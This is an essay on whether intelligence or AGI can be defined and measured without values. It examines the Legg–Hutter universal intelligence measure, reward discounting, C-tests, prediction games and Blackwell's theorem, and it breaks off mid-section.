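# Whether Intelligence Can Be Defined Without Values

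## What it would mean to define intelligence without values

Most definitions of intelligence that AI researchers use describe an ability to achieve goals in many situations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that has this ability across a broad range of tasks, on many accounts about as broad as a person's. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can define or measure this ability without relying on values, meaning standards by which some outcomes count as better than others. On one view, skill at reaching goals is a fact about a system, like its weight, and the goals can be anything. On the opposing view, calling an action intelligent already means calling it good for something, so every definition of intelligence depends on someone's idea of what is worth achieving.

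The answer can matter in law as well as in philosophy. When Microsoft and OpenAI updated their agreement on October 28, 2025, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts was to verify any such declaration. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how those experts would decide. If their standard depends on their values, two honest panels could agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

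### A father who plays chess to lose

A father plays chess with his eight-year-old daughter most evenings. He is a much stronger player, but he wants her to go on enjoying the game, so he tries to lose narrowly without her noticing that he means to. This takes some skill, because he has to work out how far ahead she can see, leave her a chance that she will find, and make his own mistakes look natural.

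In AI research, a father playing a board game with his daughter is an agent, meaning a system that receives observations and chooses actions. He observes the board and his daughter's face, and he moves pieces. His environment is whatever he acts on and receives observations from, which here means the board, his daughter and the rules, including the rule that decides who has won. His final goal, which he pursues for its own sake, is her enjoyment. Losing is only a means to that goal, and he values a close defeat more than an easy win.

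Now suppose they play on an app that gives a player one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. A rule like this, which an evaluator uses to score what an agent did, is a success criterion. Over ten games the father loses nine narrowly and wins one by accident. The app gives him one point out of ten, about what a beginner might get, but by his own standards the same moves earned him nine out of ten.

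A value-free measure of intelligence would give results that don't depend on anyone's view of which outcomes or tasks matter. Neither of the father's scores is value-free, because one depends on what he cares about and the other depends on the app makers' decision to measure winning.

### The argument against separation

The case against value-free measures fits into three premises and a conclusion:

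1. People ascribe intelligence to a system on the strength of what it does.
2. An action is intelligent only if it is useful.
3. Nothing is useful except relative to values.
4. So a measure of intelligence that people call value-free either measures nothing or contains values that nobody has stated.

The premise about action has wide support, including from some who reject the conclusion, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* gives a working definition based on performance that an outsider can measure, regardless of whether it comes from consciousness, brute-force calculation or something else. One way to avoid the argument is to reject this premise and define intelligence by a system's internal structure. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) does so with five architectural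 conditions, which it presents as non-evaluative, although it concedes that the label "True Intelligence" is itself a term of approval. This seems to avoid the argument only partly, because someone still has to explain why systems with these structures should be called intelligent and others shouldn't, and the most likely explanation is that systems built this way do useful things.

"Useful" in the second premise has to mean something like "likely to help, as far as the agent could tell", because a sensible plan can fail through bad luck. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's formula, which *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes as typical of the field, allows for this. It rates a person or machine by how far the chosen actions "can be expected" to achieve that person's or machine's aims, whether or not they succeed.

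A different worry is that usefulness is the wrong thing to look at. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks that rulers get their way mainly because many people accept their authority, and only a little because of how well they reason. This is a serious objection to goal-based definitions, but it weakens the second premise less, because that premise makes usefulness necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. MIRI's definition also partly avoids the objection, since it divides what an agent achieves by the resources it uses, and a dictator uses a great deal.

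Patel's other example, Richard Trevithick, bears more directly on the premise. Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. If his work was useful, it was useful mainly to Britain. Defenders of the second premise can say that an intelligent action must be useful to someone, but they then have to specify to whom.

The third premise has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of evaluation. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task as a pair (*E*, *U*). *E* is the environment, which determines the probability of each new observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. *U* is a function that assigns a number to the complete history of an episode. An agent's performance on the task is the expected value of *U* over the histories that the agent and the environment produce together.

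In this scheme, the agent and the environment determine the probability of each history, and only *U* determines how good each history is. If *U* returns the same number for every history, every agent gets the same score, including the father and a player who moves at random, so the measure can't distinguish between them. If *U* returns different numbers, some histories count as better than others, and a standard by which some outcomes count as better is what "values" means here. These are the only two kinds of function *U* can be, and they correspond to the two halves of the conclusion.

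The premises support only the claim that every score is relative to some values or other. Opponents of value-free measurement often need the stronger claim that every score is relative to particular values, such as those of the evaluator, of Western companies or of human beings. The stronger claim doesn't follow, because different scores could be relative to different values.

A definition of intelligence can leave the goal for others to specify. Robert Sternberg, quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), defines "successful intelligence" as your skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life, within your social and cultural setting, whether that is good grades or a career in basketball. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their measure, universal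 intelligence, expresses this as a formula. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) likewise calls for a definition that does not depend on specific tasks, goals or species. None of these requires the evaluator to approve of the goal. A detective can think a burglar highly skilled, and an onlooker can admire how well the father loses to his daughter while believing that he ought to let her learn from defeat.

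But a definition that leaves the goal blank yields a separate measure for each goal. The father scores nine out of ten at losing narrowly, and has other, unknown scores at winning and at cooking dinner. To combine these scores into a single figure for his general intelligence, someone has to decide which goals to include and how much each should count. Giving every goal equal weight is also a decision, and its effect depends on how the goals are divided, since "playing chess" could count as one goal or as a separate goal for each way of playing. The weights need not express values, because an evaluator could choose them at random, but then the result would depend on the draw. If particular values do get into a measure of general intelligence, the choice of goals and weights is the first place to look for them.

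### Four places where values can enter

Arguments about whether intelligence is "value-laden" often mix claims about different parts of an evaluation. Values can enter through the agent's own goals, the evaluator's success criterion, the choice and weighting of tasks, and the use of "intelligent" as praise. A definition can be free of values in one of these places and still depend on them in another.

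The agent's own goals are the father's wish for his daughter to enjoy herself, or whatever a machine is trying to bring about, though it isn't always clear that a machine has goals. In *The Value Alignment Problem*, a self-published essay, Bruiger (2021) objects that definitions of intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals leave "goal" undefined and don't make clear whose goals they mean. He thinks that only a system that produces and maintains itself, as organisms do, has its own goals, and that any other machine's goals could only be its programmers'. Many researchers would require much less of a system before saying it has a goal. But anyone who wants to score a system by how well it achieves its own goals first has to determine which goals are its own.

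Researchers and philosophers also disagree about whether choosing goals is part of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out that the usual definitions treat skill at reaching a goal as separate from skill at judging whether the goal is worth reaching, and they suggest that a different conception could include both. Under this conception, the father would earn some credit for seeing that his daughter's pleasure matters more than his record. An evaluator could hardly give him that credit without a view about whether he is right. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* records a related disagreement about whether a language model that forms no independent goals can be generally intelligent.

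The evaluator's criterion for success is the app's rule about wins and losses. *On Intelligence* (2025) observes that definitions of intelligence contain some such criterion, and that it has varied through history, including the comprehension of truth, the ability to adapt and the construction of theories. The evaluator's criterion and the agent's goals can coincide, as when an ambitious player enters a tournament. When they differ, a low score could mean either that the agent lacks ability or that he has a different goal. This father can play chess, but the app gave him one out of ten, a score that would also fit a man who can't play.

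The choice and weighting of tasks in an intelligence test reflect the values of whoever designs it. The designer has to decide, for example, whether to include ten games of chess and no cookery. Defining AGI involves the same kind of choice on a larger scale. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks". The first phrase may give little weight to comforting a frightened child, and the second to laying bricks.

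In a footnote to its definition of intelligence, MIRI imagines making the idea precise with a standard distribution of possible preferences and of environments. It adds that both distributions could favor human concerns, because people care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it can achieve in the solar system than inside a black hole. This weighting may well be sensible, but it would make the scale depend on human preferences, even though the definition starts from the agent's own.

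The praise in "intelligent" comes more from the word than from what is measured. The word is usually a compliment, and philosophers call a concept that both describes and evaluates, such as "healthy", a thick concept. *The Problem with Intelligence* traces the evaluative side to the use of intelligence to justify the rule of some groups over others under patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism. A writer who wants to avoid these associations can use another word. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* treats an intelligent agent as simply an "efficient agent", one that achieves its goals in general situations. This substitution removes most of the compliment but leaves the other three places where values enter unchanged, since we still have to specify what the agent is efficient at, just as we would with "useful".

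Because calling someone intelligent is a compliment, people can also confuse whether intelligence is valuable with whether values belong in its definition. A chemist can define the strength of an acid without any view about whether strong acids are good, and the usefulness of acids in industry doesn't put values into the definition.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) is mainly about the first question. Klotz separates three kinds of value that intelligence might have: survival value for a species, instrumental value as a means to various ends, and moral or intrinsic value. He thinks the evidence for survival value is weak. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and already faces dangers of its own making. Even if he is right, this doesn't settle whether the definition of intelligence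 contains values, because a trait can be easy to define neutrally and still be bad for its owner.

Klotz also believes that calling a system intelligent is a judgement about how well it handles a situation, which is an answer to the second question. So he holds that intelligence is evaluative by definition and that its benefit to a species is unproven. These opinions are consistent because handling a situation well by one standard may mean doing badly by another, such as the survival of one's species over millions of years.

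### Three answers

Bostrom (2012) is the best-known proponent of the view that intelligence and values are separable. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible artificial intellects can freely vary", which is known as the orthogonality thesis. *bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, explains that by intelligence he means skill at means-end reasoning, not a richer, value-laden kind of rationality. By this definition, the father could keep all his cunning and come to want only victory. But the thesis concerns the agent's own goals. Someone who accepts it would still need to decide which tasks to put in a test, so it doesn't by itself provide a value-free measure of intelligence.

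Majumdar argues that intelligence can be separated from values only relative to a stated standard. The claim "this system is an AGI" is neither true nor false, on his account, until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a distribution that sets how much each task counts, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. He calls absolute claims about AGI "not false but undefined". Once the standard is set, whether a system meets it is a fact about the system's behaviour, though he also argues that no algorithm can certify that fact in every case. Majumdar says little about values, but somebody has to choose the measure of performance and how much each task counts.

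Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart hold that intelligence and values are inseparable. They argue that definitions of AGI "always depend on assumptions about what is valuable to some group of people" or about which goals are worthwhile. They don't regard this as a defect, and like Majumdar, they want the assumptions stated. But his framework takes the standard as an input and doesn't further examine where it came from, whereas the three authors see the choice of standard as a political question. They object that experts are answering it without the people most likely to suffer from the results.

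This third answer may be hard to use for someone who has to write a definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts AGI definitions into five families that offer something to measure, and treats the value-laden view as a boundary case because it sets no threshold a system could pass or fail. On that reading, the experts in the Microsoft agreement could use the view to criticise a proposed test but not to reach a verdict. This seems a little too harsh on Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Under their argument, a community can still agree on a threshold if it says whose priorities the threshold reflects and lets others contest them.

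## Fixing what counts as success for an agent

Anyone who scores an agent first has to say what counts as success. The makers of a chess app can do this in one line, but a measure of general intelligence needs a rule that works for every agent and every task. The best-known attempt at such a rule is universal intelligence, defined in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, such as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. Most of these describe an individual who has to cope with partly unknown surroundings and does so well or badly. Doing well implies an objective, as Legg and Hutter had already pointed out in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). The psychologists mostly leave the objective unspecified, and so do Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence as an ability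 to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The rest of their later paper turns this definition into a formula.

### An agent with no objective

Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without goals might be intelligent in an abstract sense, although their definition seems to imply otherwise. They say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The first point is about evidence and the second is about what is worth studying, so neither is about what intelligence is. An earlier version, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), includes only the point about evidence.

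That remark is harder to refute than it looks, because it applies only to an agent that would pursue nothing whatever happened. A sleeping chess master isn't pursuing anything, but she would show her skill if she woke up and someone offered her a game. The formula covers her because it describes an agent by what it would do after any possible sequence of events. An engineer might open up an agent that would never pursue anything and find an excellent model of the weather that has no effect on what the agent does. Some people would call that intelligence, and no test of behaviour could show that they were wrong.

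Legg and Hutter also warn against tailoring a definition to the available tests. Their example is randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They think it is better to define the concept as cleanly as possible and accept that tests will fall short. By the same reasoning, being unable to observe an idle agent's intelligence is a poor reason to define intelligence in terms of goals. They could reply that a better test might detect the pattern in the sequence, whereas no test of behaviour would reveal what the idle agent can do.

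I think the remark about practical consequences matters more. The two AI researchers say they want to build powerful and flexible machines, and that consciousness or emotion concerns them only if it measurably affects performance. This is their preference about what to study. It explains why their definition includes goals, but it doesn't make one agent score higher than another.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the requirement altogether. Its measure is supposed to capture the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, "without requiring goals to be specified". Outputs that score well are correct relative to their context, so a standard of correctness seems to partly replace the goals in Legg and Hutter's definition.

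### Turning the goal into a number

To score an agent on a goal, an evaluator has to communicate the goal to it. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs, cats and most machines. Legg and Hutter instead add a channel that carries a single number, the reward, which indicates how good the agent's current situation is. In a narrow sense, the agent always has the same goal, which is to collect as much reward as it can. But the evaluator can attach reward to anything, just as a trainer can use the same treats to teach a dog many tricks.

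The method has a drawback that researchers on animal behaviour already knew about. An agent may score low because it was unable to do the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

Their first example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins, so the reward is either a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. A player who always guesses "one" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, while a player who guesses at random earns about 33 cents. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, the best guess is "two", and a player who keeps count of the results can discover this.

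Now suppose the game pays for wrong guesses instead. The coins and the player who always guesses "one" behave as before, but the player's strategy is now the worst instead of the best. Guessing "none" or "two" earns an average of 75 cents a round, guessing at random earns about 67, and guessing "one" still earns 50. Nothing about the coins determines which payment rule is right, so someone has to supply it.

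The formula treats the two payment rules as two different environments. It represents an environment by the Greek letter $\mu$ (mu), which stands for the probability of each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The agent is $\pi$ (pi), the probability of each possible action, again given everything that has happened so far. When $\pi$ and $\mu$ interact, they produce a series of rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on, one for each cycle. The agent's success in that environment is the total it can expect:

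$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right)$$

The sum adds up the rewards from every cycle. $\mathbf{E}$ averages that total over all the ways the interaction could go, weighted by their probability, because both the agent and the environment may involve chance.

Putting the reward inside $\mu$ shortens the notation, but it also makes the goal look like a fact about the world. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that, strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. They also don't want to leave the interpretation to the agent, which could then award itself the maximum. A more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" that observes the environment and assigns the rewards. Majumdar's scheme is similar in that it separates the environment from the function that scores what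 happened in it. In both versions, the standard of success comes from outside both the agent and the physical facts.

### When later reward counts for less

"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous, because rewards arrive at different times. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle and sticks to it. The other explores for 80 cycles, averaging only 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle.

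| Cycles | Steady agent's total | Explorer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better therefore depends on how much the evaluator cares about later reward, and more facts about the agents would not settle the question.

In another example, from the 2006 version, one agent acts at random throughout and earns 0.5 a cycle. A second agent earns nothing for 100 cycles, earns the maximum until cycle 5,000, and then acts at random as well. Legg and Hutter say that someone who cares only about the long run should rate them equally. Their average rewards per cycle do converge to the same value, but the second agent's expected total stays 2,400 ahead forever. So even an evaluator who cares only about the long run has to choose between totals and averages.

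Researchers usually deal with time by discounting. They choose a number $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward $i$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^i$. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when ten cycles away and about 0.004 when a hundred cycles away. When rewards are averaged with these weights, the steady agent scores 0.9 whatever $\gamma$ is. The explorer scores $0.2 + 0.8\gamma^{80}$, which is 0.21 if $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 0.94 if $\gamma$ is 0.999. The ranking reverses when $\gamma$ is about 0.9983.

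Legg and Hutter find this unsatisfactory because they want one definition of intelligence, and discounting gives a different one for each value of $\gamma$. Any fixed value also makes the agent short-sighted. At 0.95 it has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. They consider weighting the reward in cycle $i$ by $1/i^2$, which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older, much as people do. This removes the need to choose $\gamma$, but it still favours the steady agent, which by my arithmetic scores 0.9, while the explorer again scores about 0.21.

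### A limit on total reward

They solve this by dropping discounting and restricting the measure to environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent goes on. The sum in $V$ is then always finite without a discount rate. In their words, the rewards now have the temporal preference "already factored in".

In one of their small test environments, for example, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ if its action differs from the one before. Because the available reward halves each cycle, the total can't exceed 1. An agent that repeats one action for ten cycles before it starts to alternate can earn less than a thousandth of that. The reward rule itself therefore gives far more weight to early success than to later success.

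The steady agent and the explorer can no longer be compared in their original environment, because a reward of 0.9 per cycle adds up to infinity if it continues forever. But an evaluator could stop the rewards after 100 cycles and divide each one by 100, which gives the steady agent a total of 0.90 and the explorer 0.36. Doing the same with 1,000 cycles gives them 0.900 and 0.936. Both versions satisfy the limit on total reward, but they rank the agents in opposite orders. So instead of deciding how much later reward counts, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each version.

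The limit also excludes some goals. Suppose a lighthouse keeper wants the lamp never to go out, and would mind a failure in a thousand years as much as a failure tonight. To reflect this, the environment would have to withhold a fixed part of the reward until it was certain that the lamp would never fail, which can never be certain. It could instead give a small reward for each night the lamp stays lit, but these rewards would have to shrink towards zero, so a distant failure would reduce the total reward less than an early one.

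This matters for the claim that reward can represent any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes him, but uses a wider class of utility functions and defines the best behaviour by their expected value. A function that scores whole histories can represent the keeper's wish directly. So the limit on total reward isn't quite neutral between goals, although most tasks likely to be used in a test come to an end and can satisfy it.

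Legg and Veness (2011) had to drop the limit when they turned the formula into a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Their environments were randomly generated programs, and they couldn't know whether a given program would stay within the limit. They also decided against discounting, because it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has probably learnt the most. Instead, they gave every agent trials of a fixed length and counted all cycles equally.

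The choice of trial length affected how real programs ranked, as it did for the hypothetical steady agent and explorer. In trials of 100,000 cycles, MC-AIXI, a program that has a complex model of its world and learns slowly, scored highest. In shorter trials it no longer did, though the simpler agents stayed in the same order. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to score as well in short trials, but failed.

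Legg and Hutter no longer suggest that the problem has gone away. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-authored, says that the trade-off between near and distant reward in unending tasks has no unique best solution, and that someone has to choose a discounting scheme. The report is discussing how an ideal agent should plan, but a score that adds up the same rewards requires the same choice.

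### Good decisions and good luck

The expected total $V$ has another problem, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with a game. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If you say "Yes", he gives you the note. If you say "No", he keeps it. He then does the same with the next note. After a few rounds, any sensible player says "Yes" every time. But in round 13, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes". A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" in that round and survive.

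"Yes" was still the intelligent answer in round 13, given what the player knew. On their account, as on Russell's, an intelligent agent takes the actions that could be expected to succeed, even if they fail.

$V$ by itself doesn't capture this, even though it is an expected value, because it averages over chance events inside one environment, and the gun in the questioner's game isn't a matter of chance. A player who always says "Yes" gets twelve notes and is then shot, while one who happens to say "No" only in round 13 leaves with nineteen. The lucky player is better if we judge by this environment alone.

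To give credit for the sensible decision, the measure has to include the games the player might have been in, given what he had seen, and not just the one he was in. There are infinitely many of these, so the measure also has to include a way of ranking them by plausibility. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. They point out that IQ tests already rely on it. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 10, although one polynomial that fits all four numbers continues with 58.

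They measure simplicity by the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each environment receives the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The lengths depend partly on the programming language, known as the reference machine.

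With these weights, the sensible player scores higher. Saying "No" in round 13 gains seven notes in the game with the gun but loses one in an ordinary game, where "Yes" always wins the note. So "Yes" is the better policy if the ordinary game has more than seven times the weight of the game with the gun, which it does if its program is at least three bits shorter. Describing a questioner who shoots people in round 13 surely takes more than three extra bits.

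Counting only the notes leaves out the player's life, which he presumably values at more than seventy dollars. But in another possible game, whose program is about as long as the original's, the questioner shoots anyone who says "No" in round 13. The two dangers roughly cancel out, however highly the evaluator values a life, so the result depends on the ordinary game.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in making decisions, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Dropping the razor creates a problem, because the player's experience up to round 12 is equally consistent with the gun and with its absence. Without some prior view of which games are likely, it makes no sense to say that an answer "could be expected" to succeed.

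A view about which games are likely isn't a value, since it doesn't imply that any outcome is better than another. But the weights also determine how much each environment contributes to the final score. The formula has no separate term for importance, which an evaluator would need for a task they consider improbable but very important, such as stopping a new epidemic.

### Adding up the environments

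The full measure multiplies the agent's expected total in each environment by the weight of that environment, and adds up the results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, has a very high $V$ in the environment that represents chess. Its $\Upsilon$ is very low, because chess is only one term in the sum, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation would have a higher $\Upsilon$.

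AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible $\Upsilon$. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI doesn't get the most reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher weighted average. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact $\Upsilon$, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition that practical tests can only approximate.

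The weights also determine whether the steady agent or the explorer scores higher overall, at least in the two versions of their environment that stay within the limit. The steady agent leads by 0.54 in the 100-cycle version, and the explorer leads by 0.036 in the 1,000-cycle version. If these were the only environments, the explorer would win only if the 1,000-cycle version had more than fifteen times the weight of the other, which would require its program to be at least four bits shorter. This calculation uses no discount rate, but the measure still has a time preference, which comes from the lengths of programs. None of the measure's designers chose that preference because they thought later reward mattered more or less.

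Every term in the sum contains a goal, since $\mu$ always includes a rule for rewards. To this extent, the measure supports the premise that nothing is useful except relative to some standard of better and worse. Legg and Hutter could accept that premise without conceding much, because their formula doesn't require the standard to be any particular person's. A chess app that rewards wins and one that rewards narrow defeats both belong to $E$, provided the rewards stay within the limit.

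Legg and Veness's test treats opposite goals symmetrically. The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of the rewards, and they ran every program both ways, so actions that earned points in one run lost them in the other. An agent that chose its actions at random scored zero overall, as they intended. An agent that ignored its rewards and skilfully pursued an aim of its own would also score zero.

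## Measuring prediction or learning instead of success

Legg and Hutter's formula needs a rule for rewards in every environment. Scoring what a system knows or how well it learns, instead of what it achieves, is one way to avoid choosing these rules. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (*Measuring Intelligence through Games*, 2011) allow that intelligence may be partly "contemplative", but like Legg and Hutter they see no way to measure it in an agent without goals. A test of prediction seems to offer a way, because the agent only has to predict what will happen next, and whether it was right doesn't seem to depend on anyone's wishes.

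### Continuing a series and guessing a digit

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998. In each question, the test-taker has to continue a series of letters, as in many IQ tests. The designers wanted right answers that didn't depend on their own taste, so they looked at the computer programs that could produce each series. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the example *a, b, b, c, c*. If the rule is "the *n*th letter *n* times", the next letter is *c*. If the rule is "one *a*, then each letter twice", the next letter is *d*. The programs for these two rules are about equally long, so the designers reject the series. They accept a series only if the shortest programs that fit it, and any nearly as short, all continue it the same way.

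The designers also used program length to rate the difficulty of each question. Their measure, Levin's Kt, adds the length of a program in bits to the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to run. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) reports that people in early trials did worse on series with a higher Kt, and that their results correlated with their IQ scores. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that, as far as they knew, no other formal definition of intelligence had produced a usable test.

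The score of a test-taker $\pi$ is

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^{e} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h})$$

Here $h$ is the level of difficulty, $N$ is the number of questions at each level, and Hit is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The inner sum is the share of right answers at one level, and the exponent $e$ determines how much extra weight harder levels get. Suppose a test has seven levels, and one person answers everything up to level 4 and nothing above it, while another answers half the questions at every level. If $e$ is 0, the first person scores 4 and the second 3.5. If $e$ is 1, the first scores 10 and the second 14. Hernández-Orallo says that whether it is worse to fail easy tasks or more impressive to excel at hard ones depends on what the evaluator is interested in. So the designers can decide which answers are right without consulting anyone's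 values, but not how to combine them into a total score.

The right answers still depend on the reference machine. The original C-test used a very simple artificial computer, and the 2026 version uses language models. In one of its examples, the sequence is "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" works as a short program on a language model, whereas a bare computer would also need a map. In a trial with twelve language models, success tended to fall as difficulty by this standard rose (rank correlation −0.79).

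*SuperARC* (2026), by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and offers a "human-agnostic" metric based on compression and prediction. Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC treats shared culture as contamination and allows questions with rival answers. The two tests favour different test-takers, but the machine each test uses only supplies a standard of simplicity, which isn't a value, just as Occam's razor isn't one in Legg and Hutter's formula.

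A series of letters doesn't react to the test-taker, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions the criticism that such tests are too passive. Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, calls prediction "the essence of intelligence" and turns it into a game. In each round, a predictor and an evader simultaneously choose 0 or 1, and the predictor wins if the digits match. The predictor has learnt the evader if it wins every round from some point onwards. Hibbard arranges evaders in levels by how much computing time they may use. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

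This definition is elegant but hard to apply. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) proves that no program can always tell which of two predictors has the higher score, and calls Hibbard's way of setting the levels "somewhat arbitrary".

The game also has a goal, which is the same for every player. Hibbard scores a correct guess as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and his proof shows how much this matters. He builds an evader that escapes every predictor of a given size by taking a very good predictor and reversing each digit just before the output. The reversed program does nearly the same computation, but it would fail at the lowest level if entered as a predictor.

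Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, note that an agent that mispredicts on purpose does worse than a blind guesser with zero intelligence. To score a general AI system with the game, Alexander and Hibbard would order the system to act as a predictor and assume that it obeys. They don't claim to have found "the one true intelligence measure", and they say one could just as well order the system to play chess and use its chess rating as the measure.

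### One flood in a hundred days

Even if a system is designed to predict correctly, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a town by a river compares two forecasters over 100 days, during which there is one flood. Forecaster A never raises an alarm, so she misses the flood and is right on the other 99 days. Forecaster B catches the flood but gives five false alarms. A is 99% accurate and B is 95% accurate.

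If a missed flood does the town 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, A's one missed flood does 100 units of harm and B's five false alarms do 5. Counting the days a forecaster was right treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The town would prefer A's forecasts to B's only if a missed flood did less harm than five false alarms.

Supporters of prediction-based measures can reply that accuracy is a crude way to score predictions, and that compression is better. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$ and it happens, a clerk who uses her forecasts can record it in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so better forecasts allow shorter records. Suppose the clerk knows from experience how reliable each forecaster's alarms are. With A, he gives a flood a 1% probability every day, and the record of 100 days takes about 8.1 bits. With B, he gives a flood a probability of one in six after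 an alarm and zero otherwise, and the record takes about 3.9 bits. This measure ranks B above A without requiring anyone to say how bad a flood would be.

B also has an advantage that doesn't depend on compression. He is at least as useful as A to anyone who knows how to use his forecasts, however bad each of the two mistakes is. A town that hardly minds floods can ignore his alarms and be exactly as well off as with A, and a town that does mind can act on them.

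### A ranking that holds for every decision-maker

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell described a source of information, which he called an experiment, by the probability of each signal in each possible state of the world. For example, the states might be "flood" and "dry", and the signals "alarm" and "silence". Blackwell's theorem is that one source is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever their available actions, values and prior beliefs about how likely each state is, if and only if someone could produce the second source's signals by adding random noise to the first's. The noise can't depend on the state, since it would then carry information of its own.

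Suppose B's record holds up in the long run and the town has two more ways to hear about floods. The local radio repeats B's alarms but misses one in ten at random. Forecaster C has better instruments than B but is more cautious.

| Source | Alarms before floods | Alarms on dry days |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster B | 100% | 5% |
| Radio | 90% | 4.5% |
| Forecaster C | 80% | 0% |

B is at least as useful as the radio to everyone. A person who hears B directly could roll a ten-sided die after each alarm, ignore the alarm on a 1, and otherwise act as a radio listener would. On average she would do as well as the listener, and she could often do better without the die. This is the easy half of the theorem. The harder half is that if adding noise to one source cannot reproduce a second, some decision-maker would do better with the second.

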